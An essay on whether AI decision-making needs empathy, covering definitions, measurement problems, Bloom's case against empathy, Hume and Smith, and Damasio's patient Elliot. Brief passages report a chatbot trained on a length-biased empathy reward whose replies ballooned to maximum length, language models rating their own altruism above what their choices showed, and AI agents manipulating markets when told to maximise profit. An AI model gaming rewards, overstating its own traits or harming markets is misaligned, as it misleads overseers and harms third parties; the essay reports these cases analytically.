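# Emotion, reason and empathy in machine decision-making: can empathy be measured and tuned?

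## Empathy, emotion, reason and measurement

Empathy is the ability to understand or share what another person feels. The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the English word in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Researchers have never agreed on what empathy covers. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (Utanğaç and Lander, 2026) cites a review that found 43 distinct definitions.

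The question used to occupy mainly psychologists, philosophers and therapists. It now matters to engineers too, because software takes part in decisions about people. Programs screen job applicants, answer patients' questions and keep lonely people company, and their builders have to choose whether to guide them by reasoning alone or also by something like empathy. Builders who want empathy need a way to tell whether their program has it, which usually means a score for comparing two systems or a setting they can adjust.

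Most of the systems in dispute are language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. They write replies by making such predictions over and over. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen examples to change how it behaves. A reward is a number that scores a model's output during training. Training then adjusts the model so that later outputs score higher.

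### Reading, sharing and caring

A con artist on the phone to a widower might work out within a minute that the man is lonely, is ashamed of it, and would like someone to ask about his wife. So he asks about her. He does not feel lonely himself, and he does not care what happens to the widower once the money has arrived.

Empathy can be divided into three kinds. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels. Affective empathy is sharing another person's feeling because that person has it. Empathic concern, also called compassion, is caring about another person's welfare and wanting to help. The con artist has plenty of cognitive empathy but neither of the other two. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024) divide empathy in the same way in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, and they think current AI has only the cognitive kind.

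The word "empathy" can mislead here, because writers often use it for just one of these. The psychologist Paul Bloom, who wrote *Against Empathy*, uses it to mean feeling what you believe other people feel. He does not oppose compassion. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, quote his remark that cognitive empathy is "morally neutral", since good people share it with "successful con men, seducers, and torturers". They use "empathy" to mean vividly imagining what it is like to be the other person. On their account, someone who watches a friend hit his thumb with a hammer imagines the pain but does not feel it.

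Shared feeling and concern can also occur separately. A train passenger distressed by a stranger's agony may move to another carriage, while a nurse can stay calm beside a panicking patient and still care a great deal about them. *Cyberbullying Among Adolescent Bystanders* summarises research in which measures of shared feeling and measures of concern formed separate statistical clusters. Concern predicted helping, but shared feeling either did not predict it or predicted slightly less of it.

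It is less certain how many real people fit the con artist's profile. Utanğaç and Lander tested 227 adults. Those with stronger psychopathic traits (shallow feeling, manipulativeness, self-centredness) reported less shared feeling with people in photographs, but were no worse at picking the right word for what those people felt. That fits the popular picture of the psychopath who reads others well. But *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and both found deficits in recognising feelings as well as sharing them, with the deficit in sharing only slightly larger. The distinction between reading and caring holds either way, because it requires only that someone could have one without the other.

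### Emotion and reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of someone who meets a grizzly bear on a hiking trail. He judges it dangerous, feels awful, and gets ready to run. His heart pounds, his face changes, and he notices nothing except the bear. These are all parts of fear, and theorists disagree about which is essential. The entry sorts their theories into three traditions, which identify the emotion with the feeling, the appraisal of the situation, or the motivation to act. Neither philosophy nor psychology has an agreed definition of emotion.

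Motivational theories are close to a functional view, which defines an emotion by its causes and effects. Fear, for example, is whatever inner state is set off by danger, narrows attention and prepares for flight. What researchers can conclude about machines depends heavily on whether they accept this view or define emotions as feelings. If fear is a feeling, a program that feels nothing has no fear, however it behaves. Under the functional view, researchers can look for fear inside the program by searching for a state with the right causes and effects.

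Reason, in this debate, means drawing conclusions that follow from considerations one could state to someone else, and treating like cases alike. Moral rationalism, associated with Immanuel Kant, holds that moral judgement rests on reason, while moral sentimentalism, associated with David Hume, holds that it rests on emotion. Reason and emotion are harder to separate than these labels suggest. A hiker who fears a bear can give grounds for his fear, and the fear is mistaken if the bear turns out to be a tree stump, whereas nobody can be mistaken in that way about the taste of chocolate.

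### Turning a concept into a number

To measure a concept, a researcher has to fix a procedure that turns it into something countable, a step social scientists call operationalisation. Hours since the last meal is one operationalisation of hunger, but it is flawed because two animals that ate at noon may have burned very different amounts of energy since. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses this example to show that a procedure seldom measures exactly what the researcher wants to know.

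A measure must be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, but reliability alone is easy to achieve. Poldrack (2020), in *Working with Data*, notes that he could make a personality test perfectly reliable by recording the same number whatever the person answered. Construct validity is how far a test measures the thing it is named after, and no single check establishes it.

Cronbach and Meehl show how evidence about what a test measures builds up. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) The test may measure proneness to anxiety, but it could also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. The scores also correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense each student is, and at 0.68 with an established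 anxiety scale. They hardly correlate with the students' career aims or social class, which makes ambition a less likely explanation. Researchers grow more confident that the test measures proneness to anxiety as the correlations come to match what a theory of anxiety predicts and as rival explanations are ruled out.

Tests of empathy can fail this kind of check. Utanğaç and Lander's volunteers also filled in a questionnaire about their own cognitive empathy, and their scores on it had no significant correlation with their scores on the photograph task (−0.06). Both tests are meant to measure cognitive empathy, so at most one of them can be measuring it well.

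A vague quality can still be measured. The study of temperature began with the observation that some objects feel hotter than others. The height of mercury in a tube turned out to track that sensation, and observers agreed more about the mercury than about how hot things felt. Physicists then found regularities that only the thermometer could reveal, and finally a theory of moving particles explained why it worked. By then, people trusted the thermometer over touch when the two disagreed. Cronbach and Meehl call this process lifting ourselves by our bootstraps. Empathy research has rough human judgements to start from, but it has no equivalent of the particle theory, so when a test and a thoughtful observer disagree about someone's empathy, it is often unclear which to believe.

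In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that people who evaluate generative AI face this same social-science problem and should borrow social scientists' tools. They separate arguments about what a concept means from arguments about whether an instrument measures it. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) adds that broad concepts such as fairness and creativity have several reasonable definitions, so it is unclear what an evaluator should measure. The problem is severe for empathy, which has 43 recorded definitions.

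### When the measure becomes the target

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse when governments used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put this in its familiar form, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this to tests of AI. A test is informative only while its scores correlate with the underlying ability, and training a system to raise its score weakens that correlation, because the training also rewards anything else that raises the score.

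Training by reward makes the danger acute. Developers usually cannot have a person grade every output, so they train a second model to predict human preferences and use its predictions as the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if developers optimize too hard for this reward, the predicted score may keep rising while the quality people care about levels off or falls.

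This has already happened with empathy. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) needed a reward for training a companion chatbot to give empathetic replies. They had two candidate reward models, one that gave each reply a single score and one that compared each reply with a good reference answer. The first identified the preferred reply in 98 per cent of test pairs, slightly more than the second. But when the team used it as the reward, the chatbot's replies grew to the maximum allowed length within a few training steps. The preferred replies in the scoring model's training data had mostly been the longer ones, so it had learned to favour length, and the chatbot learned to write longer replies. Training stayed stable when the team used the second model instead.

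Human judges have a similar weakness. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people tend to rate longer replies as more empathetic whatever they contain.

### Four quantities called empathy

Someone who asks how much empathy a machine has could mean any of four quantities.

Empathy could be a capacity of the agent, like the one psychologists try to measure in people. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models took standard psychological tests. The models did well on cognitive empathy but scored significantly below human participants on affective empathy. A test designed for people may not measure the same thing when a program takes it, which is a question of construct validity.

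Empathy could also be a quality that readers perceive in the replies. People tend to rate AI-written replies as more empathetic than human ones. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which every participant received AI-written replies, labelled at random as written by a human or an AI. Participants rated the replies with the human label as more empathetic. The rating therefore depends partly on what readers believe about the author, and can't be determined from the text alone.

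A third candidate is a pattern inside the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for one in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download. They had it play the Dictator Game, in which a player decides how to divide 100 units of money with an anonymous stranger. The instructions, which differed by one word, cast the model as either generous or selfish, and the researchers recorded which components of its internal activity changed. Directly altering components linked to strategy, with words such as "split" and "equal", substantially changed how much the model gave. Altering those linked to sentiment, with words such as "sad" and "fun", had little effect. In this model, at least, the components that affect sharing are mostly separate from those for emotional language.

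The last candidate is a weight in decisions. Suppose an agent picks whichever option makes this sum largest:

own welfare + *w* × the other person's welfare

The number *w* is a welfare weight, which runs from 0 if an agent gives no value to another person's welfare to 1 if it values that welfare as much as its own. Estimating *w* from choices in the Dictator Game requires an assumption about how much each extra unit of money is worth. If the value of money rises with the logarithm of the amount, a common assumption in economics, the agent gives away a share equal to *w* / (1 + *w*). With no persona in its instructions, Llama gave away 46.4 per cent on average, which implies a weight of about 0.87. With a selfish persona, it gave 22.1 per cent, or a weight of about 0.28. Human players give roughly 28 per cent on average, or a weight of about 0.39. The same choices would imply different weights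 under a different assumption, and a single word in the instructions cut the model's weight by two thirds. The weight therefore describes the model in a particular setting, and may be weak evidence of any stable character.

A system can score high on one of these quantities and low on another. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) tested 24 models on altruism, which is closely related to empathic concern. Each model rated itself on a 15-item questionnaire, the usual way to assess such a trait in people, and then made 17 choices between a self-interested option and one that helped somebody else. On average, the models rated themselves at 77.5 per cent of the maximum but chose the helpful option 65.6 per cent of the time. xAI's grok-4-fast had the widest gap. It rated itself at 89 per cent but chose the helpful option 56 per cent of the time, which is hard to distinguish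 from chance over 51 answers. Llama-3.1-8B rated itself at 45 per cent but chose the helpful option 62 per cent of the time.

However, Andric framed the choices as advice to a friend so that the models would not hedge. A model that tells a friend to keep his $100 may be putting the friend's interests first, so a low score does not prove that the model gives little weight to other people's interests. The gap does show that the questionnaire predicted the choices poorly.

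### Where people disagree

Some people want machines to decide by reason without empathy, arguing that empathy favours whoever happens to be in view. Others reply that moral judgement needs emotion, and that reasoning cannot supply what a machine without emotion would lack. Rubin and colleagues are among those who hold that real empathy requires feeling and caring, so a program that only produces the right words is imitating it. A fourth position treats empathy as the weight a machine gives to other people's welfare, which a designer can set and an observer can estimate from its choices, whether or not the machine feels anything.

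There is disagreement about whether emotion and reason are separate in human moral judgement, and whether empathy tests for people actually measure empathy. For language models, it is not obvious what an empathy score measures, how emotion-like patterns inside a model affect its behaviour, or whether making a model more empathetic makes it less accurate. Even complete answers to these questions would not settle whether sympathy should influence decisions about loans, prison sentences or places on a transplant list.

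## The case for deciding by reason without empathy

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a man who helps others because he enjoys making them happy, not for reward. Kant thinks the man deserves praise, but holds that his help has no moral worth. Kant then imagines that the man's own grief has wiped out his sympathy, but he makes himself help anyway because he sees that he ought to. According to Kant, the man's help has moral worth only in this second case.

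On this view, sympathy gets things right by luck. The philosopher Barbara Herman gives the example of someone who sees a stranger struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum and immediately wants to help. Her wish is kind, but she may be helping a burglar. Someone who acts from duty first asks whether the act is right.

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant tells people to cultivate sympathy by seeking out sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because the feeling can move them to do what the thought of duty alone might not. But he also warns that when someone catches a friend's pain and can do nothing about it, two people suffer instead of one.

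It is unclear whether a program has motives that could give its actions moral worth, but the point about luck still applies. A system that helps whoever sounds most pitiable will do the right thing only when that person is also the one it ought to help.

### Bloom's argument

Paul Bloom reaches a similar conclusion from psychology, arguing mainly from results. He summarised his book in a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Against Empathy* (2016). Of the four quantities called empathy, he criticises affective empathy, a capacity of the agent.

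He first argues that people can make moral judgements without sharing anyone's feelings. Most people think it is wrong to cheat on their taxes, though they couldn't name anyone who would suffer if they did. Farnam Street's *Making Compassionate Decisions* quotes a second example from his book, about a passer-by who sees a child drowning in shallow water. The passer-by could imagine what drowning feels like, or how the parents would feel if their child died, but he doesn't need to do either to know that he should wade in.

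Bloom accepts that people who imagine themselves in another person's place become kinder to that person. He thinks this is what makes empathy dangerous, because it works like a spotlight and people help whoever it happens to land on.

People tend to feel more empathy for those who are nearby, attractive or similar to themselves. Bloom describes a European experiment in which researchers scanned the brains of male football fans as they watched another man receive electric shocks. When the researchers said the man supported the same team, brain areas involved in the fan's own pain responded. When they said he supported a rival team, that response fell, and areas associated with pleasure became active.

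People also cannot empathise with a crowd as they can with one person. In 2005 an American teenager, Natalee Holloway, disappeared in Aruba. By the psychologist Paul Slovic's count, American networks gave her 18 times as much coverage as the continuing crisis in Darfur, which killed at least tens of thousands of people. This is weak evidence about empathy in particular, since editors have other reasons to prefer a new mystery close to home. Bloom's hypothetical vaccine case is more useful because it isolates the effect of empathy. In it, a vaccination programme makes one girl fatally ill but saves many other children. Bloom expects the programme to close, because people can feel for the girl and her parents but not for the children it saved. Nobody, including those children's parents, knows which children would have died without the vaccine.

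He also blames empathy for some cruelty. Researchers in his laboratory told people about an invented atrocity in Egypt or Kenya, in which kidnappers tortured and killed journalists, and asked what the American government should do. The options ranged from doing nothing to a ground invasion. The more empathetic people were, the harsher the response they wanted. Persson and Savulescu reply that the anger comes from a separate urge to retaliate, which empathy with the victims only amplifies. They add that empathy with the offenders would restrain it.

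Instead of empathy, Bloom recommends what he calls rational compassion, which means caring about people's welfare while using reasoning, including estimates of costs and benefits, to decide how to help them. People can feel this compassion without focusing on a particular person, for example towards millions of malaria victims or people not yet born, and they can act on it cheerfully. Bloom also thinks it makes people better carers. When his uncle had cancer, the doctors his uncle liked best were calm and honest and did not mirror his anxiety. Bloom says that if he told his therapist he was anxious and she became anxious too, he would have to deal with her anxiety as well as his own. Kant made a similar complaint about catching a friend's pain.

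Some of the opposition to Bloom is about what "empathy" means. Current Affairs' *Empathy* (2017) complains that he isn't really against empathy, despite his book's title. After the Carnegie Council talk, a psychiatrist told Bloom that empathy had been a pillar of his own work for 50 years, then explained that he and his colleagues do not necessarily feel a patient's pain. By Bloom's definitions, the psychiatrist was mostly describing understanding and compassion. Even when both sides agree on definitions, they still disagree about whether shared feeling does more harm than good as a guide to decisions.

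### A girl on a waiting list

*Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson, 1995) describes the experiment that Bloom's side cites most often. Participants learned about Sheri Summers, a girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment that would ease her suffering. They could move her into a group that would get help immediately, but other children who had waited longer or needed the treatment more would then have to wait even longer. The experimenters asked some participants to stay objective while they learned about Sheri and the others to imagine how she felt.

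About a third of the objective group moved her up the list, compared with nearly three quarters of the group that imagined her feelings. That is a very large effect for one sentence of instruction, though the gap could overstate the effect of empathy alone, because asking people to be objective may itself have nudged them towards fairness.

In Batson's other experiment, participants acted as supervisors who assigned other people to tasks, and those who felt empathy for one worker were more likely to favour that worker. Yet participants who favoured a worker agreed with the others that doing so was less fair and less moral, so they were acting against their own idea of fairness. Batson concludes that empathy and the wish to be fair are separate motives that sometimes agree and sometimes conflict. This supports Bloom's claim that empathy misdirects help, but gives less support to the idea that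 empathy corrupts people's judgement of what is right.

In *Paradoxes of person‐centred care*, Summer Meranius, Holmström and colleagues (2020) also worry that hospital staff guided by empathy may give more attention to patients they can see, like or resemble. The researchers infer this risk from laboratory studies and did not observe it on wards.

None of Batson's participants had to imagine the children Sheri would overtake on the waiting list, who presumably had stories as sad as hers. An administrator who had heard all the stories might have left the list alone, or might have found the decision unbearable. The experiment shows the effect of feeling empathy for only one person out of many, which is admittedly how people usually feel it.

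### One victim or millions

Bloom's claim about numbers draws on research into the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one particular person than to a larger group described only by statistics. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid people $5 for completing a survey and then invited them to give some of it to the charity Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others read figures about hunger in Africa, such as food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi. In one of the studies, people who read Rokia's story gave $2.38 on average, and those who read the figures gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so adding the figures to Rokia's story reduced donations.

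Later studies have found a weaker effect. A meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) put the average correlation at only 0.05. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated parts of the original study with about a thousand people and found no effect. These results weaken the claim that people reliably prefer one victim to many, but donors who give the same amount for one girl as for three million children are still ignoring the number.

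Small and colleagues also tried using reasoning to fix the problem, and the result is awkward for Bloom. They taught some participants about the effect before asking for money. Those participants treated the two appeals more equally, but only by giving less to the identified child and no more to the children in the statistics, so total giving fell. The Psychologist quotes the researchers' conclusion that "Insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness". In another study, people who had just worked through arithmetic problems gave Rokia roughly half as much as people who had just answered questions about their feelings.

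In *The Scarecrow and the Tin Man*, Loewenstein and Small describe sympathy as caring but irrational, like the scarecrow in *The Wizard of Oz* who has no brain, and deliberation as rational but uncaring, like the tin man who has no heart. Deliberation can redirect a wish to help, but it often adds little motivation to help.

How much this matters depends on the decision. A donor who reasons away her sympathy for Rokia may keep the money and help nobody. A hospital with ten places on a treatment programme will fill all ten however its administrators feel, so if reasoning makes them less moved by Sheri, another child gets the place. The evidence against pure deliberation therefore applies most strongly to decisions about whether to help, while Bloom's case is strongest for decisions about whom to help. Many decisions that institutions want to automate, such as ranking applicants or scheduling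 treatment, are of the second kind.

### Can people steer the spotlight?

Bloom's critics accept most of the evidence of bias but deny that the biases are fixed. The psychologist Jamil Zaki argues that people partly choose when to empathise, seeking empathy out when it brings them closer to someone and avoiding it when it would hurt or cost them money. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne (2011) tested a version of this idea in *Escaping Affect* by showing people either one child or eight children from Darfur. People felt less for the eight than for the one only if they expected to be asked for a donation. If Cameron and Payne are right, some of what looks like an inability to feel for groups is people avoiding a feeling that could cost them money.

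Persson and Savulescu think empathy consists of imagining another person's experience. Since people can imagine things on purpose, they argue, people can use reason to decide where to direct their empathy. Someone repelled by a dirty, disfigured stranger can notice that neither feature makes his pain matter less, and then try to imagine that pain. Someone thinking about a famine can imagine one victim picked at random, and remind herself that each of the others is just as real. Persson and Savulescu admit that this will never make her concern proportional to the number of victims. Peterson, in *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?*, likewise treats empathy as a virtue that can function well or badly, and argues that it is a mistake to see it as a fixed trait.

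Some evidence suggests that empathy and reasoning work together in unusually generous people. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) compared highly altruistic people, including some who had donated organs to strangers, with similar members of the public. The researchers suggest that empathy and reasoning may combine to reduce favouritism towards one's own group. This comparison cannot show that empathy caused the generosity.

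Bloom can reasonably answer that if people must first work out by reason who deserves help and then direct their empathy accordingly, they have already made the decision by reason. Persson and Savulescu nearly grant this when they say that people may devise the best policies without empathy, but they doubt that people would stick to those policies without it. A smoker who knows that lung cancer is bad may still be helped by imagining it vividly.

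This defence of empathy depends on a human weakness that a program may not share. A program that ranks patients does not need motivation to follow its own ranking. If empathy is mainly useful for getting tired and selfish people to act on conclusions they have already reached, machines need it less than people do.

### Rules applied by machines

Such a machine offers what sociologists call mechanical objectivity, which Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, defines as the impersonal application of standardised rules. The same facts always produce the same outcome, regardless of who the person is or who is on duty. This removes special treatment for friends and for people who are good at pleading. It also protects people with little power, who are less likely to have a sympathetic contact in the office.

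Consistent decisions can still be wrong. Schenk points out that a program could apply its rules perfectly and still discriminate against Black people, or fail to predict what it is supposed to predict, making the same mistake every time. Consistency can also be harsh. A driver who returns to his car three minutes late because he stopped to help a friend find her keys gets the same parking ticket as one who lost track of time. Whether the two cases are alike depends on whether the drivers' reasons should count, and a rule about minutes cannot settle that.

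Schenk tested how much 793 students in Switzerland valued consistency and empathy in an AI judge. The students read descriptions of an AI that decided, with no human involved, whether to convict someone of an assault that caused minor injuries. The descriptions varied in whether the AI always reached the same decision when events had been the same, and whether it could empathise with the accused and the victim in a way that influenced its decision. Most students rated all four combinations on a five-point scale for how acceptable it was to let the AI decide.

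Consistency raised acceptance by 0.26 points and empathy raised it by 0.45. Empathy mattered most to students who highly valued their relationships with others and helping society. For students who cared less about those things, empathy mattered about as much as consistency. Schenk calls this an "empathy gap", because advocates of AI advertise its consistency while the public also wants empathy, which current AI lacks.

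The effects were modest, with the conditions and the students' backgrounds together explaining only 6 per cent of the variation in ratings. The study measured what people find acceptable, not what produces good verdicts, so Bloom could say that the students share the intuition he is attacking.

The study's design allowed an AI to have both rules and empathy, which weakens the idea that a builder must choose between them. A system can take people's feelings and motives into account in the same way for everyone. It would need cognitive empathy to find out what the driver was doing when his meter ran out, and a rule about how much that should count, but it would not need to share his feelings.

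Schenk sees problems with each way of closing the gap. Keeping a person in charge may reassure the public, but people have used AI systems as scapegoats for joint decisions. Giving the system an emotional manner risks deceiving people and may distract them from biases in its rules. It is highly controversial whether anyone could build a machine with genuine empathy.

AI systems are also not always mechanically objective. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. A small change of wording can also shift their decisions, as it did for Llama in the Dictator Game. A builder who wants an AI to treat like cases alike has to test whether it does, because a lack of feeling doesn't guarantee consistency.

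### The concern that reason needs

Bloom agrees with Hume that people need some emotional push to do what they have worked out is right. He thinks compassion can provide it, along with guilt, shame and concern for one's reputation. Persson and Savulescu object that compassion has the same faults as empathy. People feel more of it for friends than for strangers, and more for one named victim than for a crowd. They suspect this is because compassion comes from empathy. In his book, Bloom imagines designing a child's genes and says he would be wary of removing empathy altogether, though he would make sure reasoning could override it. Persson and Savulescu take this as a sign that he is closer to their view than he admits.

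Arguments can sometimes move people to help. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, gave people a philosophical argument based on the case of a child drowning in a pond. The argument raised donations about as effectively as a picture of a single child in need. This is good evidence that an appeal does not need a photograph of a victim, but weaker evidence that reason can motivate by itself, because the argument works only on readers who already think they should save the child.

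Bloom objects that empathy gives Sheri a larger welfare weight than another child in equal need. We can reason that nothing about the two children justifies the difference, so their weights should be equal. But the weights would also be equal if both were zero. A program that gave no weight to anyone's welfare would treat like cases alike, and it would have no reason to run a waiting list.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz, who shares Bloom's hostility to empathy, suggests that people judge types of action, such as theft or torture, and avoid thinking about the victims. This approach would naturally suit a machine that follows rules. Persson and Savulescu answer that people have also learned to be outraged by harmless things, such as working on Sundays. Any explanation of why theft is wrong and Sunday work is not must eventually mention who gets hurt.

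Principles can also be worse than the feelings they override. Loewenstein and Small cite the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's essay on Huckleberry Finn, who believes it is his duty to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, but doesn't because he feels sympathy for him. Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who pitied the people he was murdering but trained himself to resist that pity. Bloom would say, fairly, that both had terrible principles and needed to reason better. But neither could see that at the time, and only sympathy gave Huck a reason not to turn Jim in.

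A builder who follows Bloom can leave out shared feeling, and the waiting-list evidence gives a good reason to do so. The builder still has to decide whose welfare counts and how to weigh, for example, a month of one child's pain against another child's two extra months of waiting.

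## The case that moral judgement needs emotion

Hume thought reasoning alone could never settle how much one child's pain should count against another's extra months. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he limits reasoning to working out how ideas relate to each other, as in arithmetic, and what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes. If he did not care about his debts, the total would not move him to do anything. Similarly, knowing what causes house fires would not move someone to prevent one if he didn't mind whether his house burned down.

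Hume argued that moral judgements move people to act, that reason alone moves nobody, and that moral judgements therefore do not come from reason alone. Kant held that reason alone can move people, as in his example of the grieving man. Other philosophers deny that moral judgements always move people, and point to those who sincerely believe they should give to charity but feel no inclination to do it.

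If Hume is right, a decision-maker needs a goal that reasoning did not supply, but a machine may not need feelings to have one. In people, that goal comes from feelings, but a program can get it from a designer, a user or a training process. A route planner gets its destination from the user, and a chess program chooses moves to maximise a score that its programmers defined. Anyone who thinks a moral machine needs emotion has to show something more, for instance that machines without feelings end up with the wrong goals or overlook what matters to people.

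Hume traces moral feelings to a capacity he calls sympathy, which is roughly affective empathy. Someone hears a friend's voice crack, infers that he is grieving, and forms such a vivid idea of his grief that she begins to grieve too. Hume thinks people approve of generosity and justice because sympathy lets them share the happiness those virtues produce.

### The impartial spectator

Hume anticipated part of Bloom's complaint. He noticed that people sympathise more with those who share their country, language and manners, yet approve equally of the same virtue in China and in England. He argued that people correct their sympathy by judging from a general point of view.

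His friend Adam Smith developed this idea in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Smith says we judge another man's anger by imagining ourselves in his situation and seeing whether we would be as angry. We judge our own by imagining an impartial spectator, someone well informed who has no stake in the quarrel, and asking whether he could share it. Smith compares this to correcting for distance. The woods and mountains he sees from his desk fill only a small window, but he knows how large they are because he can imagine standing closer. His own losses look bigger than a stranger's until he makes a similar correction.

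Adam Smith's best-known example is a European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China. The man makes some sad remarks and sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake all night if he expected to lose his little finger in the morning. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of letting all those people die to save the finger. Smith thinks fellow-feeling is too weak to explain this, and credits reason, principle and conscience instead. A rationalist could reasonably claim him as an ally here. Sentimentalists can answer that Smith's impartial spectator still judges by what he feels, and that reason only determines the viewpoint he judges from.

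On Smith's view, the administrator of Sheri's waiting list should imagine the children she would overtake as vividly as Sheri herself. Jesse Prinz (2011), in an article that shares its title with Bloom's *Against Empathy*, calls Hume's version of this idea bad psychology. He says that people rarely take up the general point of view and that empathy is probably the main obstacle. *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment* (Kauppinen, 2013) defends the older tradition against Prinz by arguing that people can regulate their empathic reactions. The behaviour of Batson's supervisors partly supports both sides, since those who played favourites could see what an impartial spectator would say but ignored it.

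### Elliot and the card game

The best-known modern evidence for Hume's side comes from a patient whom the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio called Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot was a successful businessman until a brain tumour left him with frontal lobe damage. His intelligence survived, but he became emotionally flat and took foolish risks. According to Edge's *Caring Machines*, he also struggled to decide what to eat for lunch, when to see the doctor, or which colour of pen to use in his calendar. Damasio came to think that without emotion Elliot could not give different values to different options.

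Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, perhaps with a lurch in the stomach, and the brain stores the connection. When a similar choice comes up later, the brain revives a trace of that reaction, which marks the option as bad before the person has worked through its consequences. The person then has fewer options to consider. Elliot's surgery had damaged the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eye sockets that Damasio thinks connects choices with these reactions.

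Antoine Bechara, working with Damasio at the University of Iowa, designed a card game to test this, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. Players receive $2,000 in play money and turn over 100 cards, choosing each from any of four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but have occasional heavy fines, so a player loses an average of $250 over ten cards. The other two pay only $50 a card but have lighter fines, so a player gains an average of $250 over ten cards. Healthy players try all four decks and gradually settle on the two that pay less per card. Patients with damage like Elliot's keep returning to the decks that lose them money overall.

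In a 1997 version, Bechara's team measured how much players sweated and stopped the game at intervals to ask what they thought was going on. Healthy players began to sweat when they were about to pick from a bad deck, and began to avoid those decks, before they could explain what was wrong with them. The patients never developed this warning response. Some of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

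Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) doubted that the healthy players had been relying on hunches. Bechara's team had asked open questions, so Maia and McClelland repeated the game with a structured questionnaire that probed what players knew about each deck. They found that players knew which decks were better much earlier than the 1997 results suggested. Stocco and Fum (2007) add that players who knew more also played better. If players already know roughly what the decks pay, researchers don't need an unconscious bodily signal to explain their choices.

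Damasio's group replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured sweating. They added that their hypothesis concerns what happens between knowing and doing, whether or not this is conscious. The patients who knew which decks were bad and still chose from them fit this reply well. But researchers who later measured both knowledge and sweating found that most players knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards, and that no warning response distinguished the bad decks before players had that knowledge.

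Stocco and Fum also mention doubts about what the sweating and the patients' choices show. Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks carried the larger wins and losses, and players sweated more before choosing from them. The sweating may therefore reflect how much money is at stake. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah suspected that the patients had trouble unlearning an early preference for the bad decks, which pay well at the start. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that heavy losses came early, patients with this kind of brain damage played about as well as healthy people.

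So the card game is fairly weak evidence that unconscious bodily signals guide choices. Elliot's case is better evidence that people need emotion to run their lives, but it shows less about morality, because he scored normally on written tests of moral reasoning.

Edge's essay goes much further than this evidence allows. It argues that deciding requires wanting and that wanting is emotional, so people have nothing to fear from thinking machines unless the machines also feel. But a chess program can decide on a move, because its score guides its choice as wanting guides a person's. Pereira and Lopes (2020), in *Cognition with or Without Emotions?*, make the more careful claim that emotions prepare an organism's responses in advance, and that a machine able to imagine possible outcomes could do the same. On their view, computers will not feel fear but some will have something that plays its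 role.

### Are unfeeling machines psychopaths?

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2010 that if morality depends on emotions, current robots cannot be moral, because they have no consciousness, mental states or feelings. Programmers could at most make them follow rules. Such a robot would resemble a psychopath, who may know the rules but does not care about them, and Coeckelbergh thinks it would be dangerous. Rules conflict, and applying them requires first noticing what matters in a situation, which he thinks people do partly through emotion.

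Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, compares AI agents to psychopaths because both lack guilt, remorse and compassion but can still find effective means to their ends. The comparison is with psychopaths who plan ahead and hold down good jobs, not impulsive ones. Part of the evidence that missing emotions damage moral understanding comes from interviews in which psychopaths failed to distinguish moral wrongs, such as hurting people, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. When researchers asked why it was wrong to hit a child, some answered that it was not socially acceptable.

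The comparison with psychopaths is weaker for motives. A psychopath may want money or excitement and lacks the feelings that stop other people from taking what they want, whereas a program that issues parking tickets has no desires. Nerantzi notes that AI agents pursue goals that people have assigned to them and cannot reassess those goals. They can still do harm, for example by manipulating a market because someone told them to maximise profit. But a better goal or a firm constraint might prevent that harm just as effectively as a feeling would.

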